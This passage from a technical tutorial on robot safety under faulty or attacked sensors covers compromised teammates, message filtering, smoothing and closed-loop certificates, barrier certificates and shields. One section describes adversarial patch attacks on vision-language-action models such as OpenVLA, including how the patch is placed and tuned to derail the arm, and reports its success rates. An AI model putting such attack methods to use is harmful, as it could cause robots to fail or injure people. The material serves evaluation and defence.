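| There is a 0.2 chance that both are compromised together | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.848 | 0.69 |

A compromised teammate always reports "clear" here, so in the middle row each teammate reports "clear" at an occupied crossing with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. To get the belief, the robot multiplies the two probabilities in a row by 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities of its own reading, and scales the results to sum to 1.

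The differences affect what the robot does next. With payoffs of 10 and −100, entering is worthwhile only if the belief in "occupied" is below about 0.09. If the robot's own second reading is "clear", the three beliefs fall to 0.012, 0.085 and 0.20. It would enter under the first two assumptions and stay back under the third.

More teammates do not help if one attack can compromise them all. When five teammates all report "clear", a robot that trusts them lowers its belief that the crossing is occupied to 0.00015. If the robot allows for a 0.2 chance that all five are compromised together, its belief is 0.73, which is higher than with two teammates. Five honest detectors would all report "clear" at a clear crossing only 59% of the time, so their agreement is slight evidence that they are compromised.

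The weak point of this calculation is the 0.2 chance of joint compromise. An engineer can measure a detector's miss rate by testing it, but can't measure this way how often someone will take over the fleet's radio. Even a 2% chance of joint compromise raises the belief from 0.10 to 0.25.

### Filtering messages and tracking who is compromised

The simplest filter is a vote, which needs no estimate of how likely an attack is. In this comparison, the robot combines one reading of its own with reports from two teammates, and compromised teammates again always report "clear".

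| | Enter if at least two say "clear" | Enter only if all three say "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Enters an occupied crossing, all honest | 1.4% of attempts | 0.05% |
| One teammate compromised | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Both compromised | 50% | 5% |
| Clear crossings entered, all honest | 97% | 73% |

The stricter rule meets the warehouse's 1% limit when one teammate is compromised, and in the worst case it does no worse than relying on a single reading. However, it makes the robot turn away from some clear crossings. A single compromised teammate can also block the crossing by always reporting "occupied", as with redundant detectors.

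Learned filters can harm a team by changing honest messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) compared several defences for teams that communicate, including one that detects suspicious messages and reconstructs their correct content. This defence lowered a win rate to 80.9% because it altered correct messages. The paper's own method trains the team to spread its communication more evenly, so that no single channel is critical, and a team trained this way won 60.4% of its games under attack. The two figures come from different comparisons and don't show which defence is better. Another defence has the robot choose an action based on each of many random subsets of the messages and combine the results, so a few false messages affect only some of the subsets.

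Robots can also cross-check messages. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent passes on what its neighbours have told it, so agents receive the same message by several routes and can spot an altered copy. ("Byzantine" means that the faulty part may do anything, including send false messages.) The paper is about updates that agents exchange while learning, but the idea could also apply to sensor reports. It would protect against an attacker who alters messages on some of the radio links, but not against a compromised teammate, because every copy would contain the same false report.

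Testers should choose deliberately which messages to corrupt, rather than at random. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) points out that earlier attacks chose messages arbitrarily or used teams so small that the choice hardly mattered. In its experiments, attacks did more damage when the attacker used knowledge of the team's networks to choose the message, the victim and the moment. At the crossing, a false "clear" can cause a collision only when the crossing is occupied, so if a test spread false messages evenly over time, many of them would have no effect.

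In a more flexible defence, the policy maintains a belief about who is compromised. For the crossing, we add "the teammates are compromised" to the state. Under the assumption of joint compromise, the robot's own "occupied" reading and the two "clear" reports raise the belief in compromise from 0.2 to 0.74. A second "occupied" reading would raise it to 0.93, and the robot would then give later messages very little weight. If the robot's next reading were "clear" instead, the belief would fall to 0.38.

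*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) trained policies on this principle. In its simulated tasks, an attacker controlled one team member and had learned to do the most damage. The trained teams did as well as an ideal defence given the traitor's identity, and performed on par with a standard method when there was no attack. However, Li and colleagues cite these policies as an example of robustness that doesn't carry over, because they remain vulnerable to false observations. At the crossing, a compromised teammate could also report truthfully for weeks to earn trust, then lie once. A model in which compromised teammates always report "clear" would not cover this.

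### Altered camera images

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The network has no separate detector whose error rates an engineer could put in a table, so physical tests are especially useful.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked one such model, OpenVLA, with a printed patch. The attacker sees at most the first 40 camera frames of a task and must then use one fixed pattern for the rest. The attacker also needs some information from inside the model, including which parts of the image the model gives the most weight. The method places the patch in one of those parts, then adjusts the pattern to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to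 bend the arm's path.

In simulation, the attack, using 30 observed frames, made 73% to 91% of runs fail, depending on the type of task. Earlier patch methods with the same information caused 44% to 64% to fail. These figures include runs that would have failed without an attack. Blurring or compressing the images before the model received them hardly reduced the failures.

The researchers then tested a real robot arm with an overhead camera. They mounted an 18-by-18-centimetre patch in the workspace, roughly facing the camera, and ran 50 trials of each task with the patch and 50 without. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between two bowls.

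Drops this large are very unlikely to be chance, but Wang and colleagues report no hardware control trials with a harmless patch of the same size. Some of the failures may therefore have come from having any unfamiliar square in view. Simulations comparing the patch with others suggest that the pattern matters, but they can't show how much it mattered on the real arm. The hardware test also involved only one arm, and all the team experiments described above were simulations.

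A single attack patch may threaten many robots in a fleet. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) aims for one patch that works across viewpoints and scenes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes an attack that requires only querying the model and seeing the actions it returns, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) examines whether attacks transfer between policies with different designs. If all the robots in a warehouse run the same model, a patch on the wall of the crossing could cause them to make errors at the same time. A useful hardware test would mount an attack patch there, then a harmless one, and record two robots' detectors simultaneously in each case. If the attack patch raises the rate at which both detectors miss well above the 0.01 expected from independent errors, the team's safety calculation no longer holds.

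## Proving a safety bound before deployment

A robot that passes every test may still fail against an attacker the tests didn't include, but a certificate covers every attacker or error in a given class, provided its assumptions hold.

Two kinds of certificate are useful for robots with unreliable sensors. A smoothing certificate proves that the policy still succeeds with at least a stated probability if an attacker changes the observations by no more than a fixed total, whenever the changes occur. A closed-loop certificate proves that a run fails with at most a stated probability if the perception model contains the true error rates. These errors can be of any size, but the model limits how often they occur.

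### Smoothing a policy with noise

Randomised smoothing began as a way to protect image classifiers. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) extended it to policies in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. At every step, the robot's software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the observation before the policy receives it. The policy also trains with noise so that it learns to cope.

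The engineer runs the noisy policy many times without an attack to see how often it succeeds. If that probability is at least p, the probability of success under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. B is the attacker's budget, a limit on the square root of the summed squared changes to all inputs at all steps. If p = 0.95 and B = σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 1.645 and the formula gives Φ(0.645) = 0.74, so a policy that succeeds in 95% of noisy runs succeeds in at least 74% under any attack within that budget.

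The formula comes from the worst case, a task in which success depends on a single noise value. The robot succeeds if that value is below 1.645σ, which happens 95% of the time. If an attacker adds σ to the same input, the noise value must be below 0.645σ for the robot to succeed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about telling two distributions apart, no other event with probability 0.95 becomes less likely than this one under the same shift.

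A robot's attacker can watch the run and adapt, which an attacker on a single image cannot, so Kumar and colleagues had to prove an adaptive version of the lemma. They show that random choices do not help the attacker and that, over all possible tasks, no attack is worse than using the entire budget on one input at the first step. For a particular robot, an attack at a later moment may do more harm, for example when the robot passes a shelf, but the damage can't exceed the bound. The proof makes no assumptions about how the policy works and doesn't require the environment to be Markov.

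To apply this to the crossing, suppose the detector returns a signal strength instead of "clear" or "occupied", so the software can add noise to it. Suppose also that, with this noise, the two-reading and three-reading rules still enter an occupied crossing in 0.5% and 0.05% of attempts. If q is the failure rate without an attack, then by the same theorem the failure rate under attack is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ).

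| Attacker's budget B | Two readings, at most | Three readings, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| σ/4 | 1.0% | 0.12% |
| σ/2 | 1.9% | 0.26% |
| σ | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| 2σ | 28% | 9.8% |

The two-reading rule meets the warehouse's 1% limit up to a budget of about 0.25σ, and the three-reading rule up to 0.96σ.

An engineer can choose a larger σ to make B/σ smaller, but more noise makes the policy worse. Suppose B is 1 and the policy succeeds 95% of the time with σ = 1. If doubling the noise lowers the success rate to 90%, the certified probability rises from 74% to 78%. If the success rate drops to 80% instead, the certified probability falls to 63%.

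Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games (Pong and Freeway) and two control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill). They estimated each policy's performance from 10,000 runs and used a 95% confidence bound. For tasks with a score rather than success or failure, they applied the theorem to the probability of exceeding each possible score, then combined the results into a bound on the average score.

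In the pole-balancing task and a one-round version of Pong, the certified averages of the smoothed policies were higher than what undefended policies averaged under a practical attack. The smoothed policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the bound was loose or because their attack was weak. They prove that the bound cannot be improved without assuming something about the task. A real robot's task is rarely the worst case, so the certificate will usually be pessimistic.

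### Certifying more than the average

A good average reward is compatible with rare disasters. In their 2026 paper on certification, Li and colleagues therefore certify a risk-averse score of the total reward X:

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)], with β below 0

For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises policies with unpredictable results. At the crossing, the two-reading rule has an expected reward of 2.05 and the three-reading rule 1.69. With β = −0.05, the two-reading rule scores −10.8 and the three-reading rule −0.4, because collisions weigh much more heavily.

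The method builds on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the average reward directly by optimisation. It has four steps:

1. Run the smoothed policy without an attack and record the score of each run.
2. Work out how far an attacker with the given budget could move the distribution of runs, using a statistical distance such as total variation.
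3. Find the worst distribution within that distance. In effect, this shifts probability from good runs to bad ones. The problem reduces to a convex optimisation with only two unknowns.
4. Repeat the estimate with a larger sample, and subtract a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

In step 2, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the first observation, because an early error affects everything that follows. Taken literally, this assumption would exclude an attacker who waits until the robot reaches the shelf. Kumar and colleagues' lemma appears to cover that attacker too when the budget uses summed squares, since it proves that a first-step attack is the worst case. A safety argument that relies on the 2026 bound should include that lemma rather than the assumption.

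The certified success rate also depends on the choice of distance. Li and colleagues use total variation for budgets that add up absolute changes. With a budget of σ, an attacker can move at most 38% of the probability, so a 95% success rate certifies only 57%. Kumar and colleagues' formula gives 74% and is also valid here, because the square root of the summed squares never exceeds the sum of the absolute changes.

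The experiments covered a simulated lunar lander, the pole on a cart and a machine that wears out. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained for average reward, especially for large budgets. But too much caution lowered the bounds. For the lander, they improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

The machine example shows why moderate caution helps. The machine's wear ranges from 0 to 10, a repair costs 2, and a breakdown costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and a cautious policy sets that threshold lower. Severe wear is then further above the threshold, so a false reading is less likely to prevent the repair. If the threshold is too low, the policy wastes money repairing a nearly new machine.

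The lander results need some care because the budgets went up to 1, which is 20 times the noise's standard deviation (σ) of 0.05. Under the smoothing formula, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time gets a certified success rate of less than 1% once the budget exceeds 4σ, or 0.2 here. Over most of the range, a certificate can therefore guarantee little more than a policy's worst outcomes, which is probably part of why cautious policies do better at large budgets.

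### Why bounds weaken with more steps and more robots

The smoothing formula does not include the number of steps, because B covers the entire run. But an attacker who can shift every reading by a small amount has a larger total budget in a longer run. If each reading can change by 0.1σ, the total after T steps is 0.1σ√T for one robot and 0.1σ√(nT) for n robots. Kumar and colleagues leave teams to future work, but their theorem applies to a team if all the robots' observations are combined into one long list and every robot adds its own noise.

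| Robots | Steps | Total budget | Certified success, from 95% without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0σ | 74% |
| 1 | 400 | 2.0σ | 36% |
| 5 | 100 | 2.2σ | 28% |
| 5 | 400 | 4.5σ | 0.2% |

The bound can weaken as a task gets longer, even if the attacker's total budget stays the same. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, which has many rounds. An attacker with a small budget might be able to ruin only one round, but the theorem does not use the game's division into rounds, so its bound must also hold for a game in which one early observation decides everything.

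Likewise, a robot that makes 100 crossing attempts in a shift, with a failure rate of 0.5% per attempt, fails at least once in 39% of shifts. If an attacker has a budget of σ for the whole shift, the certificate guarantees only that this share is at most 77%.

Another approach is to certify each action separately. If the smoothed policy chooses an action with probability p above one half when noise is added to an observation, that action stays the most likely for any change to the observation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Ahmed computes this radius for the team of four robots that had to reach their goals on a grid. The result covers only one robot's next action under the smoothed policy. The robots run the policy without the noise, so Ahmed treats the radius as a check on how smooth the policy is, not as a guarantee of safety.

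A guarantee for the whole team would be difficult to prove. Four robots make up to 256 decisions in 64 steps. If each decision independently has a 99% chance of being stable, all 256 are stable in only about 8% of runs. Kumar and colleagues point out that a guarantee on the total reward is useless if it relies on every action staying the same and even one may change.

The radius is also too small for the attacks in Ahmed's tests. Each robot receives 75 input numbers, and an attack that changes all of them by 0.20 has an L2 norm of 1.73. Covering that attack with p = 0.99 would require a σ of about 0.74. Since the inputs are all 0 or 1, noise of that size would obscure most of the information.

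Training for a larger radius can also harm the robots' policy. When Ahmed added this goal in a separate step after training, the success rate without an attack collapsed. Including it in the reinforcement learning avoided the collapse and raised average success under attack by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.9.

### Certifying the whole control loop

A closed-loop certificate gives a probability that the robot stays safe, calculated from a table of error rates like the one for TaxiNet. For example, a robot driving towards an occupied crossing might look for the other robot from 3, 2 and 1 metres away and stop at the first detection.

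**Abstract the perception.** The engineer replaces the camera and neural network with an interval for the detection rate at each distance.

| Distance | Lowest detection rate | Measured rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 metres | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 metre | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The engineer combines the observation model with the robot's controller and dynamics. The robot stops after a detection and continues to the next distance after a miss. If a wet patch can make the robot slide past the 2-metre mark without taking a reading, and the engineer doesn't know how often this happens, the model includes both possibilities without assigning them probabilities. The combined model is an interval Markov decision process.

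A model checker such as PRISM finds the lowest and highest probability that the robot enters the occupied crossing, over all the detection rates in the intervals and all the possible movements. In the worst case, the robot slides past the middle reading and misses on the other two, with probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5%. In the best case, it takes all three readings and misses on every one with probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.15%. The certified bound is the worst case, so the robot enters the occupied crossing in at most 7.5% of runs.

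Even if the measured rates are exact, the probability of failure would be between 0.8% and 4%, depending on whether the robot slides on the wet patch.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that this procedure gives valid bounds for a continuous system, with a chosen level of confidence over which images are collected. The proof requires their assumption about how fast the detection rate changes within a bin and a conservative model of the vehicle's movement. For each bin and each perception output, the model must include every bin the vehicle could reach next from any exact position and speed in that bin.

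In the braking test, the car must stop more than 5 metres short of the obstacle. After a detection, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking based on the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed. The controller reacts only to the latest detector output, so a rule like "enter after two clear readings" would require adding the rule's memory nodes to the model's state.

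In a synthetic version, the researchers chose the true detection curve, so they could compare each method with known rates. As in the CARLA test, the widened intervals gave valid results at every bin width, while the unwidened intervals did so only for very small bins.

Confidence intervals taken directly from the fitted logistic curve worked almost perfectly in the synthetic test, where the true curve was logistic, but in other tests they covered the true rates less often than they should have. A method can therefore look better than it is when the test data fit its assumptions exactly.

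A safety bound can be valid even when the system is too unsafe to deploy. In the CARLA test, for example, the certified bound held for a car that crashed in about two thirds of its runs.

Closed-loop certificates are harder to compute for a team than for a single robot, and they are weaker. If one robot's control loop has 1,000 states, a combined model of five has 10¹⁵. The engineer can instead check each robot separately and add up the failure bounds, but five bounds of 1% give a team bound of 5%. Separate checks also require assumptions about what the other robots do.

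### Carrying a certificate to another environment

Peper and colleagues' validation step gives the closed-loop certificate a second probability, the chance that the old intervals still hold in a new environment.

If the detector misses 20 times in 100 trials at the second warehouse, the old upper limit of 0.176 on the miss rate is probably too low there. The engineer can raise the limit, which makes the safety bound weaker but more likely to apply.

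| Upper limit on the miss rate | Two-reading rule fails in at most | Probability that the new rate is within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.176 | 1.6% of attempts | 24% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 86% |
| 0.30 | 4.5% | 99% |

Reporting only the middle column would be misleading, because a bound of 1.6% that probably doesn't apply is less useful than one of 4.5% that almost certainly does. Even in the last row, there is a 1% chance that the detector is worse than the limit, in which case the certificate guarantees nothing.

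In Peper and colleagues' car-in-a-valley test, only the position estimate could be wrong, because the controller received the exact speed. Many real robots have to estimate both from the same camera, so the errors in the two estimates may be linked. Peper and colleagues' model also draws random environmental conditions afresh at each time step, so an engineer who wanted to model lasting darkness would have to include it in the state.

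### Barrier certificates over beliefs

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a system cannot reach a forbidden region, without listing every path the system might take. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, apply the idea to beliefs. They call a POMDP safe at time τ if the belief assigns a total probability of at most λ to the unsafe states. A function B(t, b) of time and belief proves this if it meets three conditions:

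1. At time τ, B is positive for every belief that breaks the limit.
2. At the start, B is negative.
3. B never increases from one step to the next, for any belief, any action and any observation.

B starts below zero and cannot rise, so it is still below zero at time τ. The belief at that time therefore can't be one that breaks the limit.

A small example shows how this works. The robot has received two "clear" readings, so its belief in "occupied" is 0.012. It now needs three steps to drive across and takes no readings on the way. At each step, another robot enters a clear crossing with probability 0.05, and once there it stays. The engineer wants to prove that the belief in "occupied" is at most 0.2 after the third step. If b is that belief, this function works:

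B(t, b) = b − 0.05 − 0.05t

Let b be the belief after t steps, and let B = b − 0.05 − 0.05t. At t = 3, B is positive whenever b is above 0.2. At the start, B is 0.012 − 0.05 = −0.038. Each step raises b by 0.05 × (1 − b), which is at most 0.05, while the last term subtracts another 0.05, so B never increases. B is therefore still negative at t = 3, which proves that b is below 0.2 without computing its exact value, 0.153.

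For larger problems, a computer searches for a polynomial that meets the conditions. It uses sum-of-squares programming, which relies on the fact that a sum of squared polynomials is never negative. Sum-of-squares programming works here because the belief update is a ratio of polynomials. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, since a more complicated polynomial might meet the conditions.

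The third condition is very demanding because it covers every observation, however unlikely. Suppose the robot in the example takes a reading after its first step and gets "occupied". Its belief jumps to 0.37, so no function can prove that the belief stays below 0.2. Adding a good sensor can make the certificate impossible, because a good sensor can raise an alarm. The engineer would have to change the requirement, for instance by applying the limit only while the robot keeps driving and having the robot back out after an alarm.

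Covering every action is also stricter than necessary if the policy is known. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* divides the beliefs into regions according to which action the policy chooses, with a separate function for each region. The published conditions compare each function only with itself, so an engineer should also check that the value doesn't jump above zero when the belief moves from one region to another. When the policy is unknown, the paper similarly splits the search by action, but it requires that each function not increase under any action, so each would already be a complete certificate by itself.

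The main weakness for robot safety is that the certificate concerns a belief that depends on the observation model. With a true miss rate of 0.3, the correct starting belief is 0.1 and rises to 0.23 after three steps, which breaks the limit. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes a detector that misses less often than the robot's real one.

*Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) lets probabilities vary within intervals. The barrier function must then not increase for any value in those intervals. In the crossing example, a miss rate of up to 0.176 raises the starting belief to at most 0.037. The same function B is still negative at that belief, so it proves the limit for every miss rate in the interval.

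The 2018 paper tests the method on a Mars rover that has to identify two rocks with an inaccurate long-range sensor while avoiding slippery ground. In one scenario, the rover moves closer before it measures the rocks. With the simplest polynomials, the method certified a belief of at least 0.37 in the correct type of one rock and 0.32 for the other. With third-degree polynomials, these bounds rose to 0.84 and 0.89. The sensor and the rover's policy were the same in both cases, so the first bounds were lower because the method used simpler polynomials.

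Other barrier certificates bound the probability of failure, averaging over random events instead of covering each one. A standard version uses a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in unsafe states and rises on average by at most c per step. The probability of failure within T steps is then at most the function's average starting value plus cT. For the three-step crossing, a function equal to 1 for "occupied" and 0 for "clear" has an average starting value of 0.012 and c = 0.05. This gives a bound of 16.2%, close to the exact probability of 15.3%.

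*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) shows that conditions of this type can be needlessly strict about what happens in unsafe states, because once a robot has collided, the run has failed whatever the robot does next. The paper's new conditions give tighter bounds and also cover tasks where the robot must reach a goal while avoiding danger.

### Attacks and errors outside the proof

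A pixel budget offers almost no protection against a forged object. Kumar and colleagues' Atari policies receive images of 84 by 84 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a black square of 10 by 10 pixels white in one frame is a change of Euclidean size 10. Even with fairly heavy noise of σ = 0.2, that is 50σ, far more than any useful certificate covers. With the same total budget, an attacker could instead change every pixel in the frame by 0.12, which a person might not notice and which would not add an object to the image.

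The budget can instead count how many inputs change, however large each change is. According to Li and colleagues, the framework in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* also handles budgets of this kind. The white square then counts as 100 changed pixels. At the crossing, the natural budget is the number of forged readings. With at most one forged reading per attempt, the known worst cases are 9.5% for the two-reading rule and 1.4% for the three-reading rule. These figures are certificates too, and a limit on forged readings describes a plausible attacker much better than a limit on signal strength does.

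The smoothing certificate also depends on the observation model, even though the model doesn't appear in its formula. The engineer measures p in particular conditions, and the sensor errors that occur there affect the result. If p is 0.95 by day and 0.85 at dusk, the bound for B = σ falls from 74% to 51%, and daytime runs wouldn't reveal the drop.

An average error rate gives no protection against an attacker who chooses when the errors occur. In the three-distance example, the measured miss rates are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose an attacker hides the other robot at all three distances in one run in ten, and ordinary misses in the remaining runs account for the rest of each miss rate. The perception table is still correct, but the robot fails in at least 10% of runs, more than the certified 7.5%.

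A closed-loop certificate covers some attacks, because the model checker chooses the worst detection rate within each interval at every step. The proof therefore holds against an attacker who can only move the rates within those intervals, but not against one who can make a miss certain. To cover that second attacker, the engineer needs to add an "under attack" state to the model, with its own detection rates and a limit on how often it occurs. Testing can supply the rates but not the limit, as is also the case for compromised teammates.

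Each certificate's assumptions are explicit, so someone can check them. Peper and colleagues' validation step does this check for a change of environment, and gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no judgement.

| Problem | Smoothing certificate | Closed-loop certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes chosen by an attacker | Covered up to the budget | Covered only if the error rates stay within the intervals |
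| Error rates higher than measured | Not covered; the engineer must measure p again | Covered within the intervals |
| Two detectors that fail together | Covered if the runs used to measure p included it at the right frequency | Covered if the model includes the shared cause or joint error rates |
| A forged object | Usually far beyond the budget | Not covered unless the model includes the attack |
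| Errors timed by an attacker | Covered up to the budget | Not covered if the rate leaves its interval at the critical moment |

An engineer can also combine the two certificates. Suppose the detector's error rates come from tests with the smoothing noise switched on, and the closed-loop calculation shows that the two-reading rule fails in at most 1.6% of attempts without an attack. The engineer can then use that proved bound in the smoothing formula instead of a measured success rate. For an attacker with a budget of σ/2, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 5%, well above the warehouse's 1% limit. The three-reading rule fails in at most 0.27% of attempts without an attack, so its combined bound is 1.1%, still just above the limit. The combined bounds allow for both a detector that is worse than measured and an attacker who makes small changes, but not for forged objects.

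## Blocking unsafe actions while the robots run

A shield is software between the policy and the motors that checks each action just before the robot carries it out and blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state. A certificate has to hold for every run a robot might have, so the engineer must plan for the worst readings, but a shield can use the readings the robot actually receives. The policy can be anything, even a neural network that nobody can analyse.

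If the robot could see the true state, the shield would be a table of safe actions for each state. The robot may enter the crossing only when it is clear, and may take a reading or stay back in either state. But the robot can't see the state, so it doesn't know which row applies.

### Keeping only the possible states

The simplest solution ignores probabilities and keeps the support of the belief, which is the set of states with a probability above zero. After action a and reading o, the support B becomes

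B′ = { s′ : Z(o | s′) > 0, and T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) builds a shield from these sets. Before deployment, an algorithm computes a winning region, a collection of supports from which the robot can stay safe and still reach its goal. The shield allows an action only if every reading that might follow leads to a support in the region. A robot could in theory stay safe forever without reaching its goal, but the paper rules this out for robots that keep trying every allowed action in any situation that keeps recurring.

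*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) stresses that the shape of the winning region does not depend on the transition probabilities. It also does not depend on the observation probabilities, except for which of them are zero. A wrong miss rate therefore cannot make this shield unsafe, unless the model sets the rate to zero and the detector sometimes misses.

The shield is useless at the crossing because it never lets the robot enter. The detector can miss, so "occupied" stays in the support after any number of "clear" readings. If the designer sets the miss rate to zero, a single "clear" reading removes "occupied" from the support, and the shield lets the robot enter at once.

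A careful estimate of Z contains few zeros. Support-based shields work best when the zeros have a physical cause, such as a gate that cannot open while the crossing is occupied. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses a model that contains every transition that could occur and possibly some that could not. The extra transitions can make the shield more cautious but not less safe.

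The number of supports can also be a problem, since a model with 16 states has up to 65,535 of them and one with 50 states has up to about 10¹⁵. *Compositional shield synthesis* uses smaller shields to limit how large the supports can become, while *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* looks for a large winning region instead of the largest one.

### Checking an action against a set of beliefs

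Scarbro and Mangal keep the probabilities and allow for errors in them. They start from the table of safe actions for a visible state. An action is in the row for a state if it keeps the robot in a chosen safe set with probability at least γ. (This γ is not the discount factor.) The score of an action a under a belief b is the probability that the table allows it:

φ_a(b) = sum of b(s) over all states s in which the table allows a

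With an interval observation model, many beliefs are consistent with the same readings. Scarbro and Mangal's shield keeps a set that contains all of them and admits an action only if the action's score is at least a threshold β under every belief in the set, whereas a simple shield would compute one belief and check the score under that belief alone.

Computing the exact set is impractical. Its shape can become non-convex after a single reading, and the number of corners to track grows exponentially with the number of steps. The shield instead computes a simpler set that is slightly too large:

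1. It applies the transition model to every belief in the old set. This is a linear operation, so it causes no difficulty.
2. It multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the reading in that state. Both numbers are uncertain, so the product is not linear. The shield replaces it with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies, along with some impossible ones.
3. It divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. A standard change of variables turns this division into linear constraints as well.
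4. For each state, it solves one linear program for the lowest probability the state could now have and another for the highest. These bounds define the new set.

Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that don't change. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot then receives a reading that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old belief was 0.4 and the reading was as weak as possible as evidence for state 1:

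0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

It is highest if the old belief was 0.6 and the reading was as strong as possible:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

The reading favours state 1, but it also increases the width of the belief range from 0.2 to 0.33. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold β is 0.6. The shield blocks the action because the action's lowest score is 0.538. A shield that used the middle of every range would compute a belief of 0.73 and allow the action.

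At the crossing, suppose the detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate can each be anywhere from 0.049 to 0.176. These are the scores for entering:

| "Clear" readings in a row | Score under the nominal model | Lowest score in the set |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.900 | 0.824 |
| Two | 0.988 | 0.956 |
| Three | 0.999 | 0.990 |

With β = 0.97, a shield with a single belief lets the robot enter after two "clear" readings, while the interval shield requires a third. The robust policy also needed a third reading to meet the warehouse's limit.

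The set allows deviations to vary, so it also includes beliefs that no fixed error could produce. In 200 simulated runs on TaxiNet, the taxiing benchmark, Scarbro and Mangal compared the lowest scores in the shield's set with the lowest they found by sampling possible beliefs. The shield's scores were lower by 0.048 on average when the sampled error rates could vary, and by 0.063 when they stayed fixed. Most of the extra caution therefore seems to come from the simplified shape of the set, although the samples may have missed some of the worst beliefs.

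### A guarantee that shrinks with every step

If the true observation model is within the intervals, an admitted action is safe with probability at least β, and a safe action keeps the robot in the safe set with probability at least γ. Multiplying over H steps gives

probability of staying safe for H steps ≥ (β × γ)^H

This holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, over the collection of the test images. In all of Scarbro and Mangal's test problems γ is 1, so only β matters:

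| β | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance that the robot is still safe after 20 steps. This guarantee assumes that every action uses up the full allowed risk, but the robot's estimated probability that its next action is safe is often close to 1. On TaxiNet with the same threshold, 66% of 20-step runs avoided failure.

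A 99% guarantee over 20 steps requires a β of about 0.9995. At that threshold, the robot would need five "clear" readings in a row before entering the crossing.

Neither the guarantee nor the intervals it relies on cover the case where a smeared lens makes the detector repeat its first answer. After three "clear" readings, the shield would compute a lowest score of 0.990 and let the robot enter, although the true probability that the crossing is clear would still be 0.9.

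### Failed and stuck runs

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on actions proposed by a neural network. When a shield blocked a proposed action, the robot took a random action that the shield allowed. They counted a run as failed if it reached an unsafe state, and as stuck if the shield blocked every action.

Besides TaxiNet, the experiments included Obstacle, a grid on which a robot must avoid certain cells. It has 50 states but only three possible observations, so aliasing is severe. The results below are for uniform perception, where each run draws one observation model at random from the intervals. Each row covers 200 runs per problem and uses the threshold with the fewest failures.

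| What the shield tracks | TaxiNet: failed | stuck | finished | Obstacle: failed | stuck | finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of beliefs (interval shield) | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| 500 sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 8.5% | 86% | 5.5% |
| One belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Possible states only | 9% | 91% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

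The support-based shield has no winning region on TaxiNet, so it blocks almost everything. The interval shield is more useful, and on both problems it fails less often than the single-belief shield. When Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for an observation model that caused many failures on TaxiNet, the interval shield still failed less often, in 27% of runs compared with 37.5% for the single-belief shield.

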